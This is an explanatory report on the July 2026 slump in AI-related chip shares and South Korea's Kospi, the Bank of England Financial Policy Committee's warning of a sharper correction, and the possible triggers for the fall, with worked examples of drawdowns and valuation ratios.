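# The July 2026 fall in AI shares and the Bank of England's warning of a sharper correction

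## What are AI shares, and why does the Bank of England watch them?

In July 2026 the shares of chipmakers and other companies tied to the AI boom fell steeply, with the largest falls in memory chips and in South Korea. Fortune (2026) reported that the best-known index of chip shares ended the month 23% below its 22 June record. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, met on 25 September and judged that a sharper fall was possible. According to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026), the committee also thought it more likely than at its previous meeting that several linked weaknesses in the financial system would reach a critical point.

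AI shares are shares whose price depends heavily on spending on AI. In mid-2026 they did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, the two most famous developers of AI models, because neither had yet sold shares to the public. Investors who wanted to bet on AI mostly bought shares in companies that supplied those developers.

### How one firm's spending becomes another's revenue

The supply chain starts with firms such as Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, which sell chipmaking machines to chip manufacturers. Of these manufacturers, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron and Sandisk in the United States make memory chips. The two main types are DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes processors that other firms design. The most important of those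 designers is Nvidia, whose chips train and run many of the leading AI models. Cloud companies buy the finished hardware for their data centres. AI developers rent the computing capacity and sell their models to businesses and the public.

Each company in this chain buys from the ones above it. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on servers. Its supplier books $10 billion of revenue on delivery. The cloud company spreads the cost over the servers' working life, so if they last five years, it deducts only $2 billion a year from its profit. A boom in capital spending (money put into long-lived assets) therefore raises suppliers' profits immediately but reduces buyers' profits gradually. The buyers still have to pay for the servers now, which reduces their cash. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* shows declining free cash flow, the cash left after running costs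 and capital spending, at five of these buyers: Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

Swings in demand also tend to get larger further up the supply chain. A memory maker with 100 machines might replace ten of them every year. If demand for its chips grows by a tenth, it needs ten extra machines, so it orders twenty that year. If demand then holds steady, it goes back to ordering ten, and the equipment maker's sales halve even though chip use hasn't fallen. Firms at the top of the chain therefore need AI spending to keep growing, not just stay high, to maintain their present sales. In late June, CJ Muse, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, said the market's biggest worry was whether the cloud companies would "sustain and grow their investments beyond 2026". He expected that they would.

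Forecasts at the time supported his view. According to the Bank of England, analysts in December 2025 expected the five cloud companies to spend less than $600 billion on capital investment in 2028, and by the following summer they expected more than $1 trillion. But the committee saw a weakness in so many firms depending on spending by so few companies. It saw another in circular financing, where a technology company invests in an AI developer that then spends the money on the investor's own products. Such a sale is real, but it is weak evidence of what outside customers will pay. A disappointment at one company could lead investors to lower their earnings expectations for the whole chain.

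### Measuring a fall, and measuring a price

A drawdown is the percentage fall from a peak to a later low, calculated as the low divided by the peak, minus one. A share that peaks at 200 and drops to 150 has a drawdown of 150/200 − 1, or −25%. It must then rise 33% to return to 200, because that rise is measured from 150.

By market convention, a correction is a drawdown of at least 10%, which for the same share means a price of 180 or lower, and a bear market is a drawdown of at least 20%, to 160 or lower. These thresholds are arbitrary, but traders watch them. When the chip index was 19% below its record in mid-July, Michael Field, a strategist quoted in Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks*, thought that reaching 20% "could cause further selling". The Bank uses "correction" more loosely, and has applied the word to a hypothetical fall of 45%.

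Some of July's headlines were confusing because an index can be far below its peak and still well up for the year. The main South Korean index was then about 25% below its peak but still up 60% for 2026, according to Morningstar. An index that rises from 100 to 213 and then loses a quarter of its value ends at about 160.

Valuation compares a share's price with the company's earnings. If a share costs $100 and the company earns $5 a share, the price-earnings ratio is 20. Analysts often use the forward ratio, which uses expected earnings over the next twelve months instead of past earnings. By that measure, chip shares looked expensive at the end of June, but not absurdly so. The chip index traded at about 26 times expected earnings, compared with a ten-year average of 19 and a high of 30 in 2024, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Chip Stocks’ Best Quarter Ever Is Ending With Some Wild Swings*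 (2026). Nvidia's ratio was 18, its lowest since 2018, and Micron's was about eight.

A ratio of eight would be cheap in most industries, but it can be a warning in memory chips, where profits rise and collapse in cycles. A low ratio may only mean that investors doubt the earnings will last. A share priced at $60 with expected earnings of $10 has a ratio of six, but if earnings drop back to $2, the same price is thirty times earnings. Morningstar's *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* (2026) reports that Micron's revenue fell 49% in its 2023 financial year. It also reports that Micron's forward ratio fell from 7.9 to 5.7 over the first seven months of 2026 while its share price nearly tripled, so analysts must have roughly quadrupled their forecast of its earnings.

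The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, so that one exceptional year has less effect. An index at 6,000 with earnings of 250 in the latest year has an ordinary price-earnings ratio of 24, but if its ten-year average is 150, its CAPE is 40. The Bank watches a variant, the excess CAPE yield, which inverts the CAPE (1/40 is 2.5%) and subtracts the yield on government bonds after inflation. If that bond yield is 2%, the excess yield is 0.5%, a small reward for the risk of owning shares.

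The Bank of England found that by late June this excess yield for large American companies was approaching levels last seen in the dot-com bubble of around 2000. It was still around its lowest since 2007 when the thirty shares most affected by AI were left out, so AI did not fully explain the high prices. CAPE looks backward, as the Bank acknowledged, so a company whose earnings have risen permanently will look overpriced on it for years. The forward ratio relies instead on forecasts, so judging whether AI shares were expensive in June 2026 depended largely on whether one believed them.

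### The indices

An index tracks the combined price of a set of shares, usually giving bigger companies more weight. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large American companies. "Nasdaq" can mean the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly every share on the Nasdaq exchange, or the Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's hundred largest companies outside finance. Both are weighted towards technology companies. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which traders call the SOX, covers 30 chip companies whose shares trade in the United States.

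The Kospi, which covers the main board of the South Korean exchange, depends heavily on two makers of memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix made up more than 40% of its value in May, Axios (2026) reported. If both fall by 10% and the other shares in the index don't move, the Kospi drops by about 4%.

### The rise to June 2026

The PHLX Semiconductor Index gained 87.8% between April and June, its best quarter since records began in 1994, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). The S&P 500 rose about 14% in the same quarter and the Nasdaq-100 about 25%. The semiconductor index more than doubled over the first half of the year.

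Memory-chip makers led the rise in AI shares in the first half of 2026. New chip plants are expensive and take years to build, so when AI data centres needed more memory, supply could barely grow and prices rose sharply. Micron earned $1.91 a share in the quarter to May 2025 and $25.11 in the same quarter a year later. Its shares gained 301% in the first half of 2026 and Sandisk's gained 764%, while Nvidia, which had led earlier phases of the boom, rose 4.5%, the weakest performance in the chip index. Sean Sun, a portfolio manager who held shares in several chipmakers, told Bloomberg that investors were following the bottlenecks. On 17 July, well into the fall, Micron was still up 209% for the year, Sandisk 506% and Nvidia 10%, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026).

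South Korea's market rose with its two memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix. The Kospi gained 76% in 2025, more than any other major market. It passed 5,000 on 22 January 2026, 8,000 on 26 May and 9,000 on 18 June, by which time Samsung was up 188% for the year and SK Hynix about 287%, as The Korea Times (2026) reported.

Both Nasdaq indices peaked in early June. The PHLX Semiconductor Index reached its record on Monday 22 June, and the Kospi closed that day at a record 9,114.55, according to SBS Star's *Kospi Hits Another Record High to Close at 9,114 Amid Iran Negotiations* (2026). There had been signs of strain before that. Advisor Perspectives counted only one trading day in June when the chip index moved by less than 1%, and on one day it lost more than 10%.

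All this happened during an energy shock. War in the Middle East broke out in late February and closed the Strait of Hormuz, and oil hovered around $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of about $68 over the previous decade. A memorandum between the United States and Iran in June brought energy prices most of the way back down and raised share prices further. By mid-July the two countries were fighting again. Higher energy prices add to inflation, which makes central banks more likely to raise interest rates. On 17 July, futures prices implied about a 52% chance of an American rise in September. Higher rates hurt AI shares by making it more expensive to borrow for data centres and by reducing the present value of distant profits. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5%, and about $56 at 6%.

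### The Financial Policy Committee

Parliament created the FPC in its present form after the 2008 financial crisis, through a law that took effect in April 2013. Its job is to find risks to the financial system as a whole and to remove or reduce them. The governor, Andrew Bailey, sits on it with the Bank's deputy governors, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (which regulates financial firms' behaviour) and several outside experts. A Treasury representative attends without a vote. A separate body, the Monetary Policy Committee, sets interest rates.

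The FPC's powers apply mainly to lenders. It can direct the UK's financial regulators to use certain tools, and can make recommendations to them and to others. It also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks must hold against their UK lending. The rate has stayed at 2%, so a bank with £100 billion of UK loans, after weighting them for risk, needs £2 billion more of its shareholders' money. In a downturn the committee can cut the rate so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. It does not control the price of Nvidia or Samsung shares or have a duty to protect the people who own them.

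The committee met on 27 March, 26 June and 25 September 2026 and is due to meet again on 19 November. It publishes a record of each meeting. Twice a year it also issues a longer *Financial Stability Report*, and members of Parliament question the governor and his colleagues about it. The July edition used data up to 25 June, three days after the chip index peaked, so its assessment of AI shares came before the fall.

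The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches chip shares in New York and Seoul even though the UK's share indices hold few AI companies. American AI companies alone make up roughly a quarter of the value of the world's stock markets. On the Bank's figures, the S&P 500 accounts for about half of that value, and AI companies for about half of the S&P 500, up from a quarter in 2022. London is also one of the places where the world's banks and funds lend to one another. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) gives this as the committee's reason for watching foreign markets, calling the UK "an open economy and global financial centre".

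In the July report, Bank staff considered a scenario in which investors lost faith in AI profits, American shares fell 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rose by 3.5 percentage points. UK output ended up 2.2% lower. About half of that loss came from more expensive credit and a little over a third from lower share prices. The staff thought UK banks could withstand this because they had already passed harsher tests, and the report describes a fall in shares on its own as unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. The committee was concerned about a fall that coincided with trouble elsewhere. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) reported that in September the committee thought the Middle East conflict had made a simultaneous slump in credit and share markets more likely.

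The 45% is a judgement about risk, not a forecast. Such a judgement concerns what could happen, how bad it would be and whether the system could bear it, rather than what someone expects to happen. If the chance of a crash within a year were one in ten, the sensible forecast would be no crash, but a committee responsible for the banks should still prepare for one. Bailey kept to this distinction when the BBC asked him on 1 October about the danger of a bursting AI bubble. In the interview, summarised in *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026), he said "some correction of asset prices" was possible sooner or later, but gave neither a date nor a size.

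This makes the Bank's view hard to refute, since neither a calm year nor a crash would show whether it was right. Its reasoning is easier to check. The committee argued that borrowed money, many investors holding the same positions and the weight of a few companies would make any fall in AI shares worse, and the July 2026 fall is a chance to test that.

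## How did the fall unfold, and how deep did it go?

The fall began after the record highs of 22 June and lasted a little over five weeks, reaching its July low on the 29th in New York and the 30th in Seoul. By then the PHLX Semiconductor Index was about 29% below its peak and the Kospi about 39% below its own. Most of the losses came in short bursts, with large rebounds between them. On 31 July the Kospi rose 18% in one day. Accurate figures for the July fall range from about 10% to 44%, depending on the index, the dates and even the time of day used.

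### From the peak to 2 July

Investors started to pull out in June. They withdrew about $11 billion from American chip-share funds in the week to 24 June, the most in any week this century, after putting in about $12 billion over the previous two weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch. What’s next?* (2026). Chip shares in New York held up at first, and the chip index ended June only 2% or 3% below its record. In Seoul, the Kospi fell sooner, from 9,114.55 on 22 June to roughly 8,300 at the end of the month, a loss of about 9% in six sessions.

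The chip index lost 6.3% on Wednesday 1 July and 5.4% on Thursday 2 July, according to *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026). Micron fell more than 10% on Wednesday alone. Sandisk, Applied Materials and Lam Research each fell roughly 10%.

The two daily falls amount to a loss of 11.4%, because the second applied to a price that had already dropped (0.937 × 0.946 = 0.886). The 12% in that headline comes from adding the two falls and rounding up. The difference is trivial here, but it grows with the size of the daily moves, and by the end of July it mattered a good deal in Seoul.

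Chip shares regained a little ground over the following week. The index was about 13% or 14% below its record at the close on 2 July. Before trading began on Monday 13 July, it was a little over 11% below the record and still up 83% for the year. This was a fairly ordinary correction after so steep a rise.

### The week to 17 July

That Monday the Kospi fell 8.95% to 6,806.93. SK Hynix lost 15.37% and Samsung 10.7%, one session after SK Hynix shares began trading in New York. The Korea Exchange had now used its circuit breaker, a temporary halt in trading after a steep fall, seven times in 2026, according to Lee's *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off* (2026). The index had also fallen 7.8% on one day and 5.3% on another in the previous couple of weeks.

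The next three sessions were nearly as volatile. On Tuesday the Kospi fell by almost 5% before closing 0.76% higher, as Lee reported in *KOSPI closes higher after wild swing, Kosdaq hits year low* (2026). It rose 6.2% on Wednesday and fell 6.4% on Thursday. It ended Thursday at about 6,816, within ten points of Monday's close and a quarter below its June record.

Memory makers had the worst losses in New York that week. On Thursday 16 July, Sandisk fell 12.6%, data-storage drive maker Western Digital 9.2%, Micron 5.6% and Nvidia 2.4%, according to AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026). On Friday the chip index fell another 1.6%, to 11,673.89. That took it 20% below its record and into a bear market, the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 reported in *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25% Sandisk、美光最慘* (2026).

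By that close, 19 large American companies, nearly all in technology, had lost more than a quarter of their value since the end of June. Sandisk had fallen the most, by 40.4%, and the others included companies at many points of the AI supply chain. Corning, which makes optical fibre for data centres, had lost 39.5%, and Intel 31.9%. The three big American equipment makers had each lost between 26% and 30%, about as much as Micron. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, had lost 26.5%, erasing nearly all of its gain for the year. Even after these losses, seven of the 19 shares had more than doubled since January.

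Asian shares also fell on the same Friday. Kioxia, Japan's main memory maker, dropped 16%, the Nikkei 225 index of large Japanese companies fell 5%, and TSMC lost about 7% in Taiwan, according to ستير (2026), in *موجة بيع مكثفة لأسهم الرقائق والذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times report. Seoul's exchange was closed that day.

### A lull, and then three days in Seoul

The further selling that some had feared at the 20% mark did not come immediately. In the week to 24 July the chip index lost at most about 5%, roughly half the previous week's loss. In Seoul the Kospi closed at about 6,756 on 27 July, less than 1% below its level of 16 July. Samsung's share price, at about 254,000 won, was almost unchanged from two weeks earlier, and SK Hynix's was less than 2% lower.

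Accounts of the next few days disagree about dates, partly because Seoul closes before New York opens. SK Hynix and Samsung fell steeply on Tuesday 28 July, though World Socialist Web Site's *Major global selloff in chip stocks* (2026) puts the falls on Monday 27 July. Lee's *'Black Tuesday'* (2026), published in The Korea Times on Tuesday afternoon, gives the closing prices, and an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *South Korea’s Kospi index sinks more than 9% on heavy selling* (2026), confirms the day. Monday's losses were in New York, where the chip index fell 2.23% and Sandisk 11%.

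On Tuesday the Kospi opened 5.26% down, and at 10:14 a.m. the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes. The index closed 10.84% lower at 6,023.63, with SK Hynix down 14.65% and Samsung 13.39%. In Tokyo the Nikkei lost 4%. Kioxia, which at one point in the boom had been Japan's most valuable company, fell more than 18%, taking its loss over the past month to 50%.

The selling then returned to New York, where Sandisk fell 14.2%, bringing its two-day loss, including Monday's, to 24%. Micron dropped as much as 8.9% and the chip index fell 4.49%, while the S&P 500 rose slightly. A senior share trader told the Financial Times, "I can’t remember seeing anything this bad or violent."

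In Seoul, the Kospi rose at first on Wednesday 29 July, reaching 6,228.52. By 12:32 it had fallen far enough to trigger another circuit breaker, and it later fell into the 5,200s, at least 12% below Tuesday's close. It recovered about half of that loss and finished at 5,663.24, down 5.98% on the day, according to Lee's *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off* (2026). SK Hynix fell 9.61% and Samsung 5.23%. Taiwan's main index lost 4.65% and the Nikkei 2.81%, which left the Nikkei about 17% below its June record.

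On Thursday the Kospi rose more than 5% and came close to 6,000, but it fell back as individual investors sold into the rebound, the South Korean business daily 이데일리 reported in *‘또 하락 마감’ 코스피…'6000피 ·700닥' 탈환 실패* (2026). It closed at 5,593.56, a level implied by the next morning's point gain in Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks stage dramatic rebound, trigger buy-side sidecars* (2026). This was the Kospi's lowest close of the fall up to the end of July. Its intraday low came in the middle of Wednesday's session.

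The chip index reached its own lowest close in New York on Wednesday 29 July, about ten and a half hours before Thursday's close in Seoul. It gained 8.3% over the next two sessions but still ended the month 23% below its record, according to *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%，AI开支狂潮面临信任危机* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Those two figures put the index about 29% below its record at Wednesday's close (0.77 ÷ 1.083 = 0.71).

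Seoul's rebound was far larger. Lee (2026) reported in *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally* that the Kospi gained 17.91% on Friday 31 July, its biggest one-day rise ever. It had risen by more than 10% in a day only once before, in October 2008. SK Hynix gained 29.95%, just short of the exchange's 30% limit on daily moves, and Samsung gained 26.81%.

### The depth of the fall

The table gives three measures for the main indices and shares, all based on closing prices. Several entries are calculated from published prices and percentages, so they may be off by a point or so.

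| Index or share | Change in July | From June peak to July low | Change since January, at 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −21% | about −29% | almost +60% |
| Kospi | about −21% | −39% | about +55% |
| SK Hynix | −26% or worse | −47% or worse | about +164% |
| Samsung | −20% or worse | −40% or worse | about +118% |
| Kioxia | – | −50% or worse | – |
| Sandisk | almost −50% | −50% or worse | about +400% |
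| Micron | −29% | −29% or worse | about +185% |
| Intel | −35% | −35% or worse | about +145% |

"Or worse" means the figure is a minimum. Micron ended July down 29% from its price at the end of June, so its fall from highest to lowest close was at least that large and probably larger, since chip shares rebounded in the last two sessions. For SK Hynix and Samsung, the middle column starts from their prices on 18 June, shortly before the Kospi's record. Kioxia's 50% is its loss over the month to 28 July.

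American chip shares and South Korea's Kospi index each lost about 21% in July. From peak to low, however, the Kospi fell by ten percentage points more than the chip index, even though it also includes carmakers, banks and food companies. The July figure leaves out the 9% the Kospi had already lost in late June, and an 18% rise on the last day of July offset most of its losses from the previous three days.

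The drawdown is the better guide to the risks that worried the Bank of England. Investors who had borrowed to buy SK Hynix had to satisfy their lenders at the prices of 29 and 30 July, and the rebound on the 31st came too late for those who had already sold. The Kospi's drawdown was severe, at 39% in under six weeks. That is not far from the 45% fall in American shares that the Bank's staff assumed in their scenario, which was spread over six quarters. But the American market is far larger than South Korea's.

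July was also the worst month for the PHLX Semiconductor Index since October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, and its companies lost $2.2 trillion of market value. Micron had its steepest monthly fall in more than a decade, and Intel had its steepest since September 2000, as the dot-com bubble was deflating. TSMC lost the most in dollars. Its American-traded shares fell only 15%, but that amounted to more than $380 billion, slightly more than Micron lost with a fall nearly twice as steep.

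The losses look smaller against the rise that came before. The Straits Times' *South Korean stocks tumble a second day, sparking trading suspension* (2026) reported that the Kospi was at its lowest since April on 29 July, so the fall had undone about three months of gains. Even at its low, the index was up by about a third for the year, and the chip index was up by nearly half.

### Why the published figures differ

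The chip index moved so sharply in July 2026 that starting or ending a measurement one day later could change the result by several percentage points. On nearly half of the month's 22 trading days, the index closed at least 4% higher or lower than the day before. Each day's highest and lowest prices were at least 2% apart throughout the month, which had not happened since 2020.

The largest gap in the published figures is between two measures of American chip shares. ABC News reported on 17 July that SMH, a fund that holds the 25 largest chip companies traded in the United States, had dropped 9.5% in a month. The PHLX Semiconductor Index lost 21% in July. The fund's figure excludes the rout of late July, but that explains only a minor part of the gap, because the index had already lost 18.2% that month by 17 July.

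The starting date explains some of the remaining difference. The fund's figure covers the month to 17 July, so it starts in mid-June, before chip shares reached their record, and includes the last days of the rise. The fund also gives more weight to the biggest companies, above all Nvidia, which fell much less than the memory makers. An investor in a chip-share fund could have lost half as much as the best-known index did.

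Whether Nvidia's shares rose or fell depends on the start date. They rose in July, as did those of Broadcom, another chip designer. But all 30 companies in the chip index, including Nvidia, were worth less at the end of July than on 22 June, when the index peaked, and more than half had lost at least 25%.

The reported size of the fall also depends on the time of day. At lunchtime in Singapore on 29 July, the Straits Times correctly reported that the Kospi had fallen as much as 8.2%, for a loss of more than 18% in two days. The two-day loss then deepened to more than 21% before narrowing to 16% at the close.

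The same thing happened on a smaller scale in New York on 17 July. Micron's gain for the year shrank from 209% in the afternoon to 197% at the close, and Sandisk's shrank from 506% to 471%.

The size of the fall also depends on which peak is used. The Kospi set its record close on 22 June, but it had reached a higher level, 9,385.59, during trading on 19 June. The Korea Times compared closing prices with that higher figure, and so reported a drop of 39.7% on 29 July. Measured from the record close, the drop was 37.9%. The largest figure, about 44%, compares the highest and lowest levels reached during trading. Few people can have bought at the first and sold at the second, so closing prices give a fairer picture of what investors lost.

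Monthly figures can also mislead when they are taken before the month ends. At the close on 29 July the Kospi had lost 31.8% since the end of June, more than in any month of the Asian financial crisis of 1997, according to Lee. Two sessions later, its loss for July had shrunk to about 21%.

SK Hynix lost 27% over the three sessions to 30 July, with daily falls of 14.65%, 9.61% and 5.64%. The Korea Times put the loss at 29.9%, which is the sum of the daily falls, but adding daily percentages distorts larger moves. On 31 July the share closed at 1,718,000 won, still more than 5% below its 27 July close of about 1,816,000 won, although the paper wrote that the day's 29.95% rise had erased the losses of the previous three days. The Kospi was also 2% below its earlier level, while Samsung slightly more than made up its losses.

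Gains since January are the hardest of these figures to compare with a monthly fall, because the two percentages start from different prices. At the close on 28 July, SK Hynix had lost more than a third of its value in the month but was still up 138% for the year. If the share cost 100 in January, it cost 238 on 28 July. If that was two-thirds of its price at the start of July, it began the month at 357 (238 ÷ ⅔), about 3.6 times its January price and a gain of 257%.

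The share fell from 357 at the end of June to 238 in July, and would have to rise by 50% for investors who bought at 357 to recover their loss. Those who bought in January lost a little under half of a very large profit.

SK Hynix fell 15% over the next two sessions, from 238 to about 203 on the same scale, which cut its gain for the year from 138% to 103%.

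## What triggered the fall?

AI shares fell in three bursts in July 2026, each after different news. At the start of the month, investors worried that cloud companies had built more computing capacity than they needed. In the week of 13 July, TSMC raised its spending plans, a Beijing company released a cheap and capable AI model, and the Bank of Korea raised interest rates. The crash in Seoul on 28 July came just after a Chinese memory maker's stock-market debut and a report that Nvidia might guarantee the financing of an enormous OpenAI data centre.

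Market reports tend to explain a fall with whatever happened that day, so these causes need checking. A real trigger has to come before the fall, and shares in the companies it threatens most should fall the most. These checks can rule out a cause more easily than confirm one, because so much happened in each of those weeks.

### How a small doubt becomes a large fall

A simple formula shows why modest news can move a share price so far. If a company's cash flow grows at a steady rate for ever, its share is worth next year's cash flow divided by the amount by which the discount rate exceeds the growth rate. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require for holding the share.

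A share with a cash flow of $3 next year, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 5% is worth 3 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or $100. If investors lower their growth estimate to 4.5%, the price drops 14% to 3 ÷ 0.035, or about $86. At 4% growth, the price is $75, a drop of 25%, even though next year's cash flow hasn't changed. Lowering the growth estimate to about 3.8% would be enough to produce a fall of 29%, the size of the chip index's drawdown.

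Fast-growing companies are more sensitive because the gap between their discount rate and their growth rate is small. A share with a cash flow of $7 and growth of 1% is also worth $100 at a discount rate of 8%, but it loses less than 7% if growth slips by half a point. A rise in the discount rate lowers a share's value as much as an equal cut in growth, so higher interest rates are a possible trigger.

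The formula assumes steady growth for ever, which no chipmaker achieves, and it fits memory makers particularly badly. At the end of June, Micron traded at about eight times expected earnings and Nvidia at 18 times. With earnings in place of cash flow and a discount rate of 8% for both companies, a half-point cut in long-run growth would lower Micron's price by about 4% and Nvidia's by 8%. But Micron fell 29% in July and Nvidia rose. This suggests investors mainly doubted memory makers' profits over the next few years and worried less about the distant future of AI.

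Those profits depend heavily on the price of memory. Suppose a company sells memory chips for $1,000 that cost $400 to make. If chip prices drop by 20%, its revenue falls to $800 and its profit falls by a third, from $600 to $400.

Analysts didn't cut their forecasts by nearly that much. Micron's ratio of price to expected earnings fell to 5.7 in July, roughly in proportion to its share price, so the expected earnings must have stayed about the same while investors paid less for them. This makes the trigger harder to identify.

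### Profit-taking

Some analysts told ABC News that the fall was mostly profit-taking, in which investors sell some of their shares to lock in gains. Part of this selling is mechanical. For example, if a fund keeps $10 of every $100 in chip shares and those shares rise 88%, as the chip index did between April and June, the fund will hold $18.80 of chip shares out of $108.80, assuming nothing else moves. To get back to 10%, it would have to sell about 42% of its chip shares. Many funds make such adjustments around the end of a quarter, and the chip index's first steep fall came on 1 July, the first day of the new quarter.

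The pattern of losses also fits profit-taking fairly well. Sandisk had risen most in the first half of the year and lost almost half its value in July. Nvidia had risen least of the 30 companies in the chip index, and it gained. But CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, had lost about as much as Micron by 17 July, even though its shareholders had much less profit to take. At the end of June it can have been up by only about a third for the year, against 301% for Micron.

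Profit-taking also doesn't explain the timing beyond the first few days. Investors had large gains to protect in May and June as well. CFi.CN's *芯片股三季度开门黑 两天重挫12%* (2026), a Chinese market report, called the losses of 1 and 2 July the largest two-day fall since 5 June. After the June fall, buyers came back and took the index to a record within three weeks, but in July they stayed away.

### Doubts about AI spending

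The most common doubt was whether the cloud companies would keep increasing their spending. Reuters' *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch* (2026) blamed the poor start to July on high valuations and questions about how long the capital spending boom could last.

StockStory's *Applied Materials, Semtech, and Nova Stocks Trade Down* (2026) says that an analyst at the bank Citi questioned whether cloud companies would keep spending so heavily if they couldn't show investors a return. It also cites reports that Meta planned to sell access to its AI computing power. Meta had told investors it might spend as much as $145 billion on capital investment in 2026. If it had capacity to spare, it might have built too much, and it and its rivals might soon order fewer chips.

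The losses on 2 July fit this explanation. According to CFi.CN, makers of chip equipment and materials led the decline, with Teradyne, Entegris and KLA each down more than 10%. Equipment makers have the most to lose if chip demand merely stops growing. CoreWeave's fall also makes more sense under this explanation, because Meta would be competing with it for the same customers.

The evidence on timing is weaker. StockStory publishes brief, formulaic explanations of daily price moves, and its explanation of this fall appeared on the afternoon of 2 July, when most of the two-day fall had already happened. Meta's plan can also be read more favourably, since a company takes less risk in buying servers if it can rent out the spare ones.

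TSMC's results on Thursday 16 July raised the same doubt. Its profit and revenue both beat expectations, and it announced higher capital spending than it had forecast. The equipment maker Applied Materials was down 4.6% on Friday afternoon, even though higher spending at TSMC means more sales for equipment makers and should have lifted their shares. Micron and Sandisk, which don't sell to TSMC, were up at that point.

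Investors may have taken the plan as a sign that the industry was about to build too many factories. A chip plant costs almost as much to own when it is idle as when it is running. If TSMC expanded for demand that never arrived, its profits would fall first and its orders for equipment would collapse later. TSMC's American-traded shares fell 2.3% on Thursday and more than 3% by Friday afternoon. Its shares in Taiwan rose 1.2% on Thursday, AsiaOne reported, but probably before the results came out, because TSMC released them in the afternoon and Taiwan's exchange closes at 1:30 p.m.

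By the time TSMC announced its plan, the market had been falling for more than two weeks, and the Kospi had already dropped steeply on Monday 13 July. The plan may have added to the selling but can't have started it. The same is true of the cloud companies' results, because the largest companies usually report on the second quarter in the last ten days of July, after the first two bursts of selling. Investors may have sold in anticipation of those results, and Alphabet fell 4% on 16 July.

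The underlying argument about returns began long before July. Critics told ABC News that AI would have to pay off within years because companies couldn't sustain current spending for decades. Supporters replied that profits always lag behind construction, as they did with the internet. Neither side had much new evidence in July, which may be why smaller news items such as Meta's spare servers got so much attention.

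### Kimi K3

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the Chinese model that unsettled investors, on 16 July, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot promised to publish them so that anyone could download and run the model.

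Moonshot AI acknowledged in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed the two strongest American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Investors cared more about the price. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that K3 produced, compared with $50 for Fable 5, according to CFi.CN's *Moonshot K3模型性能逼近美顶尖AI 低价震撼市场芯片股大跌* (2026).

Cheap competition could hurt AI shares by reducing what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and so what they can afford to spend on computing. K3's low price could also hurt them if it means that good models need fewer chips than investors had thought. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Chinese developers generally design their models to use less computing, partly because American export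 controls limit their access to advanced chips. It also reports that one customer, the delivery company DoorDash, splits its work, using Anthropic's models for the hardest tasks and Moonshot's for lighter ones.

The evidence for the first of these is good, because the companies with the most to lose from a cheap rival fell in value. On Friday 17 July, shares in Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer that competes directly with Moonshot, fell nearly 30% in Hong Kong. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, said that estimates of what OpenAI and Anthropic were worth had dropped by $314 billion, as reported in *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

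K3 does not easily explain the fall in chip shares. Nvidia should be the most exposed if AI needs fewer advanced processors, but CFi.CN put its fall that Friday at 1.2%, less than the chip index's 1.6%. Kioxia, which makes memory, lost 16%. K3 is an odd reason to sell shares in memory makers, because at one byte per parameter it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory just to hold its parameters, and every company that runs its own copy needs that much again.

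Lower prices don't necessarily reduce spending either. At $15 instead of $50, customers spend as much as before if they use 3.3 times as many tokens. Liu (2026) reported in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that analysts expected demand for computing to keep rising. The title refers to January 2025, when a cheap model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, caused a similar fall in American technology shares, which recovered. In Shanghai, shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 5.4% on the Monday after K3's release because investors there expected competition between AI developers to increase spending on chips.

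Some reports also blamed K3 for falls that had other causes. *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) attributed a drop of more than 6% in South Korea to the news. Seoul's exchange was closed that Friday. The Kospi fell 6.4% on Thursday, the day of the release, when the Bank of Korea had also just raised rates. The chip index lost about 10% over the week, but only 1.6% on Friday, the first full session in New York after the release. K3 may explain part of Thursday's losses as well, but it can't explain those from Monday to Wednesday.

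Moonshot published the model's parameters on 27 July, the day before the crash in Seoul, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The release was expected because the company had announced the deadline eleven days earlier.

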